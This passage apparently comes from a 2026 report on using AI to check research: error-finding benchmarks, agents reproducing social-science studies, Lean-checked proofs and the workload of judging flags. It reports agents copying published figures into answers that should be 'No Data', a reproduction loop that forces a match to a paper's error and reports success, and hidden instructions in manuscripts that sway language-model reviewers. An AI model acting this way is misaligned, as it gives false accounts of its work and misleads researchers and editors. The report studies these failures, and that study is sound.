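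A checker's recall also depends on the mix of errors. A checker that finds 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of design flaws has a recall of 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 42% on real papers if four-fifths of their errors are design flaws. Litvak gave each category about the same weight, and the true mix in psychology is unknown. One could estimate the mix from the errors AI systems find, by assuming that the kinds they rarely catch are more common than they appear. As Litvak points out, this fails for errors that no system catches.

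SPOT only partly avoids this problem. Its errors are real, but each was clear enough for a reader to notice and an author to admit, so the test probably leaves out many disputed or subtle ones. A better test would have experts examine a random sample of papers with their data and code, then compare the errors they found with those the software found.

### What the models may have seen before

A model may also identify an error because its training data described it. Thousands of web pages discuss the Alzheimer's paper and the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet, so a model that reports those faults may only be repeating what the pages say. Famous retractions therefore can't measure what share of errors a model detects unless they happened after its training data ended.

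Planting errors doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model that had read the original paper might notice a changed sentence. Xi and colleagues therefore used papers first posted after January 2025, by which time the stated training data of four of their five models had ended. Litvak used papers that were already public and did not test whether the models knew them.

Son and colleagues limited SPOT to papers from 2024 onwards. This was a sensible precaution for models released by early 2025, but it offers less protection with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came later and could have been trained on the papers, the withdrawal notices or SPOT's own list of errors. The Paper Assistant Tool can also search the web, where withdrawal notices are public. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the same model missed 13 of the 29 errors on its own. Testing on a new set of errors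 discovered in late 2026 would give a more trustworthy figure.

### Judging whether research is worth doing

In all these tests, the AI has to say whether a paper contains a particular mistake. A paper can be free of mistakes and still address a trivial question or use a method that was unlikely to answer its question. Editors and funders have to judge these things too, and so would any system that chose which AI-produced papers to examine more closely.

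*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

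The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher in 77%. The other models scored between about 41% and 59%, within the range that guessing could produce. Scores on a test this small are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

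Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

Some failures have specific causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap.

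The human figure of 77% applies to pairs that the team had selected for being clear-cut. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used little reasoning and no web search. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time.

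The deeper problem is that nobody carried out the proposed research, so when a model and the experts disagree, either could be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals that were reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Its size reduces the problem of small numbers, but the labels are still opinions. Unlike an error in a proof, which a counterexample can settle, the value of a research idea may take years to become clear.

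## Re-running studies and checking proofs by machine

Checking whether a paper's numbers follow from its data usually requires re-running the analysis, which took Brodeur's teams an average of 13 days per paper. AI agents can now do much of this work in minutes or hours. An even stronger check is possible in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language.

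### One reproduction, step by step

Kubota and colleagues tried their system on a 1996 sociology paper by Bryson about the kinds of music people dislike. The paper uses the General Social Survey, whose data are public. The system had to rebuild three tables and a figure without the original code, and it handled each one in the same way:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads the paper and writes down the variables, the statistical models, who is in the sample and how to treat missing answers. It then uses the survey's codebook, which explains each column of the data, to match the paper's variables to columns.
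2. The model writes a program from these notes, and the system runs it on the data. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. If the program works, the model compares the output with the published table, scores the match from 0 to 100 and lists the differences.
4. The model revises the program, working from both the best version so far and the latest one. The loop ends when the score reaches 95 or after 100 attempts.

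Small choices can ruin an analysis like this. On the third attempt at the first table, the program treated Hispanic ethnicity as missing for 93% of respondents. This left 37 people in a model that had 756 in the paper, and reversed the direction of two effects. The best attempt, the eighteenth, scored 74. It estimated the effect of education at −0.332, close to the published −0.322, but its sample was still 29 people short. The other two tables scored 63 and 85, and only the figure reached the target of 95.

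Two student co-authors rebuilt the same results by hand in about 45 hours, while the AI system cost about $55. Kubota and colleagues judged the students slightly more accurate on parts of the first table and the AI better on the rest. The comparison covers only one paper and one pair of students, and the researchers had already cut the survey down to the variables that might be relevant.

### Why a match can hide an error

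The system revises its program until the output matches the paper, so it treats every difference as an error in the program, even though the error is sometimes in the paper.

Suppose a survey records a missing age as 99, and the original authors forgot to remove those records. Their paper reports an effect of 0.15, but the correct analysis gives 0.10. On its first attempt, the system removes the records and gets 0.10. It lists this as a discrepancy and tries other ways of handling age. On the thirtieth attempt it leaves the 99s in, gets 0.15 and stops. It would then report a successful reproduction, even though its first result was the correct one.

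A match can also happen by luck. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of landing close enough to a published number, the chance of at least one match would be 64% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and a whole table is much harder to match than one number. Still, a match is weaker evidence when a system has tried more versions.

People are also tempted to force a match. The students found that Bryson's paper didn't explain how it identified Hispanic respondents, and they warned that such gaps invite "force-fitting". Kubota and colleagues reply that a match found by trial and error is still useful because it shows that the paper left something out. That is true if the system also reports its failed attempts. A person should probably see the first discrepancy before the system tries to remove it.

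A better design hides the paper's results from the agents. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original data, a description of the methods without any results, and empty tables to fill in. In early trials, the agents could see the results and often copied them.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with ten questions that could not be answered from the supplied files, so the correct response was "No Data". With only the files, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex gave that response every time. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents sometimes took the missing number from the paper.

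The team then added an instruction to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Codex fell further, to 60%, but Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than with the paper alone. Access to the paper, rather than the added instruction, seems to have lowered Claude Code's score, although ten questions are too few to say much about small differences.

Withholding the whole paper also has a drawback, since Codex more often failed to produce an answer without it. Kohler's approach of removing only the results keeps most of the benefit.

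### How often agents reproduce published results

Four large tests in 2026 measured how often agents succeed. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the agents had different materials and the researchers used different standards.

| Papers tested | What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 251 in political science | Data and original code | Matched all main estimates in 94% of papers |
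| 54 in four social sciences | Data and original code | Answered every question correctly for 78% of papers (Claude Code) or 36% (Codex) |
| 48 in economics and political science | Data and a description of the methods | Got the direction right for up to 91% of estimates |
| 169 in the social and behavioural sciences | Data, the claim and the paper's text | Reached the same conclusion in 80% of studies and nearly the same effect size in 24% |

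The political science figure comes from *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026), which sampled 384 papers published in three leading journals from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 109 had no public files and another 24 had restricted data. Xu and Yang's system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, which is 94% of the papers it could test but only 62% of the sample. Missing files or restricted data therefore explain 133 of the 147 failures. After weighting the sample to represent all papers in the journals, Xu and Yang estimated that the reproduction rate rose from 30% before the journals adopted data-sharing rules to 80% afterwards.

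"Fully reproduced" here covers only the estimates in the main regression tables, not their standard errors, which measure uncertainty. A paper could therefore pass even if it was wrong about which results were statistically significant. The system also repaired faulty code in ten papers. That is sensible when the problem is a broken file path, but the verdict should include a record of each repair.

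Apart from the ten unanswerable questions, Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that had come out identically in three manual runs, so nearly every wrong answer was the agent's error. Claude Code answered 93% of the 221 questions correctly, but papers had about four questions each on average, and it answered all of them correctly for only 78% of papers. If a journal used this agent in the same way on 1,000 sound papers, about 220 would appear to have at least one problem. A second run or another agent could remove some of these false alarms, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

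Codex often failed because it couldn't install missing software or correct file paths that worked only on the authors' computers, problems that had little to do with statistics. Claude Code fixed all such problems by itself.

Agents may also remember published results from their training. On an older test with 28 social science papers, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed that information, Claude Code answered 89% of the questions correctly and Codex 76.5%. Memory probably doesn't explain much of the result on the 54 newer papers, because the team had anonymized those too, and Claude Code did no worse on papers published after its training data ended.

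### Rebuilding an analysis without its code

Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistake in it, so having an agent write new code from the paper's description is a more demanding check. Kohler and colleagues tested this on 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in a tool called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the estimates it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time.

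More than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval around the published figure. This is a lenient standard for a reproduction, since the correct analysis of the same data should give the same number. No agent rebuilt more than about a quarter of the tables almost perfectly.

The largest group of discrepancies came from gaps or mistakes in the papers' descriptions. In one dataset the code for Democrats was 200, but the paper didn't say so, and one agent assumed it was 100. Checks like this could help authors find such gaps before they publish.

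They are less useful for deciding who is at fault. Another AI agent had proposed a cause for each discrepancy. People who audited a sample agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were meaningful, but confirmed the proposed cause in only 33 of 49 cases. An agent's results can also vary between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agent several times on the same paper, between 25% and 32% of paired estimates differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single failed attempt to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

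Holtdirk and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. Each agent received a claim and chose its own analysis, so the test was closer to a robustness check than a reproduction. For 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases, compared with 83% for the human analysts. Claude was not necessarily more accurate, because it may have followed the paper more closely, while the people were free to pursue analyses they thought better. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with those of the human analysts.

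The agent recovered the effect size almost as often from the abstract alone (22%) as from the full paper (24%). It may have chosen its analysis mostly based on the claim and the data's columns. In every version, its input indicated the expected direction of the effect, so its agreement with the original conclusion wasn't fully independent.

### What a run costs

Xu and Yang's system took a median of less than ten minutes for papers it could run, and up to about an hour for the most complex. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run at $5 and ran each study five times, for a maximum of $25 per study. Kohler's most accurate agent was also the most expensive.

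*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest cost, at $1.67 per paper. In its system, one pair of agents runs each paper's code, editing scripts when necessary, and saves the results. Another pair compares these results with those in the paper and writes a report. The system scores each paper from 1 to 4, where 4 means fully reproducible.

Zhang and colleagues tested PaperRepro on *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a set of social science papers that experts had already assessed. Its accuracy was 21.9% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier system's. Alizadeh and colleagues give the earlier best as 36.6%, which would put PaperRepro at about 45%. That is better than guessing among four scores, but it means PaperRepro disagreed with the experts on more than half of the papers.

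Re-running studies cheaply is therefore much closer to being solved than judging the results reliably. At $1.67 a paper, a journal could easily afford to re-run everything it publishes, but it would still need a person to look at the differences unless it was willing to act on scores that are often wrong.

### AI-led teams against human teams

Most tests of agents check whether their numbers match the original results. Brodeur and his colleagues also tested who finds the coding errors. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which either worked without AI, used it as an assistant, or let it lead with as little human guidance as possible.

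*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports that AI-led teams reproduced 37% of results, compared with 94% for people alone and 91% for people with AI. The AI-led teams also found fewer errors of every kind, suggested weaker robustness checks and took longer. Kubota and colleagues note that these teams did particularly badly with conceptual coding mistakes that led to incorrect handling of the data.

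People with an AI assistant found fewer major errors than people without one, so adding AI to a human check doesn't automatically improve it. The people with the assistant may have trusted its reassurances or spent time on its suggestions, but the comparison doesn't show which.

These results are old by the standards of AI, since the first version of the study appeared in 2025. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* describes the AI-led result as a likely lower bound on what AI can do. Later agents have almost certainly exceeded the 37% reproduction rate. Claude Code reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers in Alizadeh's sample without human help, although those were different papers, chosen because their code worked.

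It is less clear whether agents have caught up with people at finding errors in code. None of the four large tests in 2026 had agents and human teams search the same files for mistakes. Models have become much better at finding errors in text and proofs, so they have probably improved at finding them in code too. Repeating Brodeur's experiment with current agents would be the best way to find out. The question matters because Brodeur's earlier project found coding errors in about a quarter of studies.

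### When a test needs new data

Replication is harder to automate. ReplicatorBench, a test by Nguyen and colleagues (2026), covers 19 studies for which experts had documented a replication. An agent must extract the claim and methods from the paper, find suitable new data, and decide whether the result meets criteria set in advance.

Alizadeh and colleagues report in their summary that models extracted information reasonably well but did much worse when they had to reason about evidence and methods. Nineteen studies are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a language model graded some of the answers. But the difficulty is plausible, because an agent trying to repeat a survey finding has to decide whether a later survey asked a similar enough question, and experienced researchers can disagree about that.

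The original data were unavailable for some of the studies that Holtdirk and colleagues used, so the agent received data from a replication instead. It recovered the original effect size less often with these data. Effects also tend to shrink when people do the replication, so the agent may not be at fault. An agent can help analyse new data once someone has collected them.

The data needed to repeat a study often don't exist yet. An agent can download the next wave of a public survey, but a psychology experiment needs participants and a cancer study needs cells or animals. Cheaper computing does little to reduce the cost of obtaining these.

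### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A computer can check a proof completely, without new data. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and theorems already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Machine checking works best on formal proofs. A reviewer may skip a tedious calculation or accept a step because it looks familiar, but a proof assistant's kernel checks every line in the same way. Whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, readers have to trust the kernel rather than the author, and the kernel is small enough for specialists to examine closely.

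Lean verifies the formal statement, though, and people still have to confirm that this statement says what the paper claims. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that beyond any number N there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Someone might translate it incorrectly as:

for every N there is a number p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

This version is trivial to prove. Setting p = 0 makes the condition after "if" false, because 0 is never greater than a positive whole number N. An if-then statement with a false condition counts as true, so Lean would accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about twin primes.

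Definitions can cause the same trouble. A theorem about how fast an algorithm runs needs a definition of a computing step. If that definition accidentally counted an enormous search as one step, a slow algorithm would appear fast. An author can also add an unproved assumption as an extra axiom, so readers should check which axioms a proof uses, and Lean can list them.

Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. A reviewer may need to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, even if the proof is thousands of lines long. But the reviewer still has to understand the subject, and an error in a definition can be easy to miss.

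### How fast experts examine famous results

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 got both kinds of check. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which one must choose "true" or "false" for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that no algorithm could do fundamentally better:

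time needed ≥ 2^(δn), for some fixed δ greater than 0

Refuting it requires algorithms that beat this bound however small δ is. OpenAI released such a result on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October.

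To simplify a proof, researchers have to understand why it works, so they would probably notice if the formal theorem didn't match the famous hypothesis. The Lean check could not detect such a mismatch. A shorter proof is also easier for others to check and build on.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs checked in Lean, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Lattice cryptography protects data using geometric problems meant to be hard even for quantum computers. The main result was a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems.

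Banks and governments also needed to know whether their encryption was still safe, which depends on the exact problems their systems use and the size of those problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards built on lattices, but the panel expects the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

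The panel's assessment is dated November, so it was available when the papers came out. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST (2026) said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its standards. For comparison, *Nature* took more than two years to retract the Alzheimer's paper after Schrag reported the suspect images.

Both cases are exceptional. Many results in computer science depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and many organisations are adopting lattice cryptography, so experts had strong reasons to drop other work. The proofs were public, and checking them didn't require unavailable data or laboratory materials. These quick checks are good evidence that experts can check important AI research in days, but little evidence of how often anyone will check an ordinary AI-produced paper.

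### What no re-run can detect

A study with invented data passes a rerun as easily as one with real data, and if its files are tidy and its code works, it could even score better than an honest study with restricted data. Kubota and colleagues point out that in most fabrication cases the authors deliberately withhold the raw data, so an agent could not rerun the analysis. It would report missing data, as it would for many honest studies.

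Re-running a study also fails to detect a bad measure. Bryson counted how many of 18 kinds of music each person disliked and used the total to study social exclusion. Sociologists could argue about whether disliking a kind of music means wanting to keep its fans at a distance, but the system would produce the same table whichever side was right.

Assumptions about cause and effect can be just as hard to test. Xu and Yang demonstrated their system on a study of whether smaller polling stations in Colombia led to more vote buying. To estimate the effect, the study used the official maximum size of a polling station and assumed that this limit affected vote buying only by changing how large the stations were. The system matched 31 of the 35 published estimates, and the other four needed restricted data. But Xu and Yang acknowledge that no statistical check could directly test the assumption.

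Re-running many studies together can at least reveal a suspicious pattern. Xu and Yang applied the same checks to 92 papers that used this kind of method. The method's estimates were typically three times as large as those from a simpler analysis. Among observational studies, the gap was larger when the method was statistically weaker. This suggests that the assumption fails in some of the papers, but it doesn't identify which ones.

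A study can also answer the wrong question. An official who wants to know whether a training programme raises wages might receive a paper showing that participants enjoyed it. If the data were genuine, the measure sound and the code correct, an agent would still report a full reproduction. Noticing the problem requires knowing what decision the official is trying to make.

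## Whether the checks could keep up with AI-produced research

Software can check a paper for errors for less than a dollar and re-run many analyses for a few dollars, so computing costs no longer limit how many papers get some check. In the formula *c* × *d* × *a*, automation could raise coverage (*c*) to nearly every public paper. It also raises detection (*d*) for the faults that software finds well, such as invented references and broken proofs. It does much less for *a*, the share of found faults that lead to an editorial notice, because people still have to judge the flags, authors have to answer them and editors have to decide what to do. Software also doesn't help much with claims that can't be checked without new data.

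### How much work the flags create

Suppose researchers publish 40,000 papers a month, roughly the number arXiv received in September 2026. Assume that 5% contain a serious error, that a checker reads every paper and finds 70% of the serious errors, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers. Assume too that an expert needs three hours to decide whether a flag is right. Then, each month:

- 40,000 × 5% = 2,000 papers have a serious error
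- 2,000 × 70% = 1,400 of them get a flag
- 38,000 × 5% = 1,900 sound papers get one too
- 1,400 / 3,300 = 42% of the flags are right, which is the checker's precision
- 3,300 × 3 = 9,900 hours go into judging the flags

That would take about 62 people working full time, at 160 hours a month each, and more than half of the flags they judge are false alarms. Even so, the software saves a lot of work. Checking all 40,000 papers without it would take 5,000 people if a close reading took 20 hours per paper (another assumption).

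The answer depends heavily on the inputs. This table changes one at a time:

| Changed input | True flags | False flags | Precision | Full-time judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 1,900 | 42% | 62 |
| 1% of papers have a serious error | 280 | 1,980 | 12% | 42 |
| 11% of papers have a serious error | 3,080 | 1,780 | 63% | 91 |
| The checker finds 90% of serious errors | 1,800 | 1,900 | 49% | 69 |
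| It flags 1% of sound papers | 1,400 | 380 | 79% | 33 |
| It flags 22% of sound papers | 1,400 | 8,360 | 14% | 183 |
| Each flag takes 13 working days | 1,400 | 1,900 | 42% | 2,145 |

The 11% comes from *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. It drew on 110 reports in which teams re-ran and varied published analyses. The checks overturned about 3.5% of the papers and substantially weakened another 16.5%. The institute counted all of the overturned papers and half of the weakened ones. The 22% matches the share of papers with reproducible results on which Claude Code got at least one answer wrong in Alizadeh's test. The 13 days is the time Brodeur's teams spent on a paper.

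Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% nearly halves the work of judging flags, while better recall slightly increases it by adding true flags to judge. A developer who wants editors to use a checker should probably work on false alarms first. The time needed to judge each flag matters even more. A mathematician can confirm a counterexample in minutes, but an argument over whether a simulation matches observations could take days.

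Some of the starting assumptions favor the software. When Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-5 read machine-learning papers, it flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 27% of them. If a checker flagged that share of 40,000 papers, judging the flagged papers would take about 200 people.

The volume of research is growing too. At arXiv's recent growth rate of 40% a year, the number of judges needed would rise from 62 to 87 after one year and 121 after two. Jayaram and colleagues report that submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from 45,354 in 2025 to an estimated 74,000 in 2026. These increases are gradual, though, and a better checker could offset several years of them.

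### Who would judge the flags

If the rates in the example held for all of the world's 10 million or so yearly publications, judging the flags would take about 2.5 million hours a year. That is less than 3% of the time spent on peer review in 2020, which was well over 100 million hours according to an estimate cited in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues.

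Reviewers also seem to miss many weaknesses. In one experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, editors sent out a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses. Reviewers found two on average, and sixteen per cent found none. So if reviewers moved a small part of their time to following up flags from a decent checker, they would probably catch more errors overall.

The difficulty is getting people to judge the flagged errors. At five Elsevier journals, the share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017, and about 10% of reviewers write half of all reviews. Judging a stranger's alleged error is less rewarding than reviewing a new paper, and a judge who upholds the flag may make an enemy. The work also requires specialists, so 62 people from the wrong fields would be of little use.

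Overloaded people may pass the judging to another AI. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Pangram that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full, although the conference prohibited this. AI review could work better if it were done openly, as in the "AIrXiv" they imagine, a repository where an AI agent reviews each paper over several rounds, authors answer each criticism, and papers that survive get a higher confidence rating. This would also automate part of the authors' side of the process. But authors would still need a person to appeal to if the agent kept marking a correct proof as wrong, as some authors said Google's tool did.

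Software companies have met the same bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review now limits speed at Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code. Once one step takes almost no time, the slowest remaining step sets the pace. In the example, 9,900 hours of judging would remain even if the checker were free and instant.

### From a confirmed error to a notice

Suppose the judges make no mistakes, all 40,000 papers are in journals, and 1,400 confirmed errors reach the editors each month. If editors act on 21.5% of them, as they have with PubPeer complaints, they will issue about 300 notices, covering 15% of the 2,000 faulty papers. That is roughly ten times the 1% to 2% estimated earlier for papers with bad images. If editors act on only 1.6%, as they have so far with papers containing fabricated references, they will issue about 22 notices, covering 1% of the faulty papers.

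Better software cannot remove this limit. Even perfect detection would raise the share of faulty papers that are publicly corrected from 15% to only 21.5%. At 70% recall, editors would have to act on 71% of confirmed errors for half of the faulty papers to be publicly corrected.

Editors might well act less often as complaints accumulate. At 1,400 a month, they would total nearly 17,000 a year, more than all the retractions in the record year of 2023, and the example covers only a fraction of the world's papers. Many of the errors would need a correction rather than a retraction, but each would still take an editor's time, and authors would contest some of them. In the Institute for Replication's project, the two sides still disagreed over 23% of articles after discussion. At that rate, there would be about 320 disputes a month here.

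Editors may respond better to confirmed errors, however. A judge's written confirmation gives an editor more evidence than an anonymous comment does, and once IEEE had clear evidence, it retracted most of the papers that researchers had traced to authorship adverts. Nobody has yet tested how editors respond to a steady supply of confirmed errors.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

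If an AI system uses a statistical method wrongly in a paper, a checker built on the same model may miss the error. A checker built on another company's model may miss it too, because the two models are trained on much of the same text.

Average recall can hide this problem. Suppose 40% of the errors in AI-produced papers come from misunderstandings the checker shares, and the checker finds only 10% of those but 70% of the rest. Its recall on AI-produced papers would be 46% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70%), even though it scored 70% on human papers. In the example, the checker would find 920 of the 2,000 faulty papers instead of 1,400, and the drop in flags could make the research look better.

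There is little direct evidence on whether AI checkers share blind spots with the AI systems that write papers. All of Litvak's systems missed the same seven errors, which shows that AI checkers share weaknesses with each other. Gehrunger's finding that AI flagged fewer major errors in recent mathematics papers is consistent with shared blind spots but has other explanations. GPT-5 found errors planted by GPT-5 more often than those planted by another model, but this isn't very reassuring, because errors a model plants on purpose are ones it can already recognize.

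The test by Kirgis and colleagues is more encouraging. AI reviewers found many of the weaknesses in the AI agent's work, but the agent failed to fix them. So other AI systems can detect at least some of the bad judgement in AI-conducted research.

Using checkers from several companies should help a little, but it is better to rely on checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. A database search won't find a nonexistent reference, however confident a model is that it exists, and the proof checker Lean will reject an invalid step even if every language model would accept it. Kubota and colleagues make a similar argument for running code and comparing its output with the paper. These methods are weakest for questions such as whether a measure suits its purpose, where shared misunderstandings may also be hardest to notice.

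Human researchers share blind spots too. A whole field can learn the same bad statistical habit from its textbooks. But a field also has critics with different training, and that variety could shrink if a few AI models did most of the world's checking. Jayaram and colleagues worry about this, especially for the humanities. Researchers could measure the problem by collecting AI-produced papers in which people had found errors, then comparing the share of those errors found by the model that wrote each paper with the share found by other models.

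### When authors run the checker first

Authors can use the same checker before publishing, which is mostly a good thing. One author who tried Google's tool said it found an "embarrassingly simple bug" the team had missed for months, and fixing it took seven or eight pages of new technical content. At ICML, 31% of authors who answered the survey said they had run new experiments because of the tool's review.

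The checker is much less useful after publication, though, if authors have already run it. Suppose every author in the example runs it and properly fixes what it finds. Of the 40,000 papers, 600 still have a serious error, so the share falls from 5% to 1.5%. The checker missed those 600 the first time, so running it again may find almost nothing.

A different checker that found 30% of the remaining errors and wrongly flagged 5% of sound papers would do better. It would produce 180 true flags and 1,970 false ones, a precision of 8%. The papers would be better than before, but the judges would spend about 36 hours on each error they confirmed, about five times the previous seven hours.

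A falling number of flags would also be hard to interpret, because careful authors would fix the underlying mistake but a careless one might only delete the sentence that set off the flag. That would replace a visible contradiction with an omission, and all the systems in Litvak's test sometimes missed omissions. Jayaram and colleagues warn that pre-checking could remove the obvious problems from weak papers, making it harder for reviewers to recognise those papers as weak. Some authors may also try to manipulate the checker directly. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that hidden instructions in a manuscript can change a language model's review.

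Pre-checking is still worthwhile, because an error caught before publication doesn't harm readers or need an editor to handle it. But checks after publication should use something the author's checker didn't have, such as a different model, the raw data, new data or a specialist.

### When a correction comes too late

Journals take about two and a half years on average to retract a paper. The Institute for Progress estimates that papers get 2.5% of their citations in the first year, 7.5% in the second and about 12% in each of the next three. By the time of an average retraction, a paper has had only about 16% of the citations it would otherwise receive. The institute also reports that retraction cuts later citations by about 60% almost at once and by 80% or more within a few years. Even after this delay, a retraction can therefore prevent most of a paper's later use.

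AI could change this by speeding up follow-up research. If later work appeared twice as fast, two and a half years would produce as much of it as five do today, and 46% of the citations would arrive before the notice. AI systems could also build on a result within hours, before any reader has had time to comment. Researchers built on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and a wrong result could spread as quickly.

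Automated checks could keep up with AI-produced research, since a program can read a paper on the day it appears. But an unconfirmed flag is a poor reason to reject a paper, because at 42% precision most flagged papers are sound. An AI system that finds a flagged paper could test the claim itself before building on it, which may take very little effort for a computation or a proof.

Repairing the damage may also be easier than it looks, because most citations don't matter much to the paper that makes them. The Institute for Progress cites a survey in which researchers said a paper with 50 citations had a "major influence" on about 7.5% of the citing studies and a "very major influence" on another 2%. Someone would therefore have about five studies to re-examine after a retraction. If AI systems recorded which earlier results each conclusion depended on, which people seldom do, software could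 find those studies and re-run the affected steps.

For this to work, software would need to be able to read retraction notices. Retraction Watch's open data already make this possible for whole papers, but a more useful notice would identify which claims had failed, because a paper with one bad table may also contain sound results. The notice would also need a date and a link to every version of the paper, so that a system working from an old preprint would find it. This would take little work compared with most of the alternatives, but it wouldn't help with errors for which no journal has issued a notice.

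### Research that companies never publish

Readers, replicators and public checkers can only examine research they can see. AI companies do a large and growing amount of research with AI, and much of it stays inside the company.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, so the figure doesn't show how much useful research the agents did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

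Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. OpenAI used a different measure, so the two companies' figures can't be used to tell which has automated more.

None of these figures measures how often the research is right. Companies do check it. OpenAI says that people still decide which results to pursue, and that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Internal checkers also usually have code, data and logs that outsiders lack. Companies have a reason to check, because one that relies on a false result to train an expensive model loses its own money. They have less reason to check a claim that a model is safe, because other people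 may bear much of the harm if it is wrong.

The public cannot check unpublished research. If 60% of AI-produced research were public (an assumed figure), software that checked all of it would still cover only 60% of the total. If the software caught 70% of errors and editors acted on 21.5% of those, about 9% of faulty research would be publicly corrected, compared with 15% if all the research were public.

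Outside assessors can partly fill this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluator METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

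The reason is plausible, because competitors could use such details. METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't repeat its reasoning, and much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This arrangement is closer to a financial audit than to post-publication scrutiny, because the public has to trust the auditor.

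### Random audits

A random audit doesn't need to keep up with the number of papers. Auditors choose a sample at random, examine it closely, and use the result to estimate the error rate in all the papers. The margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

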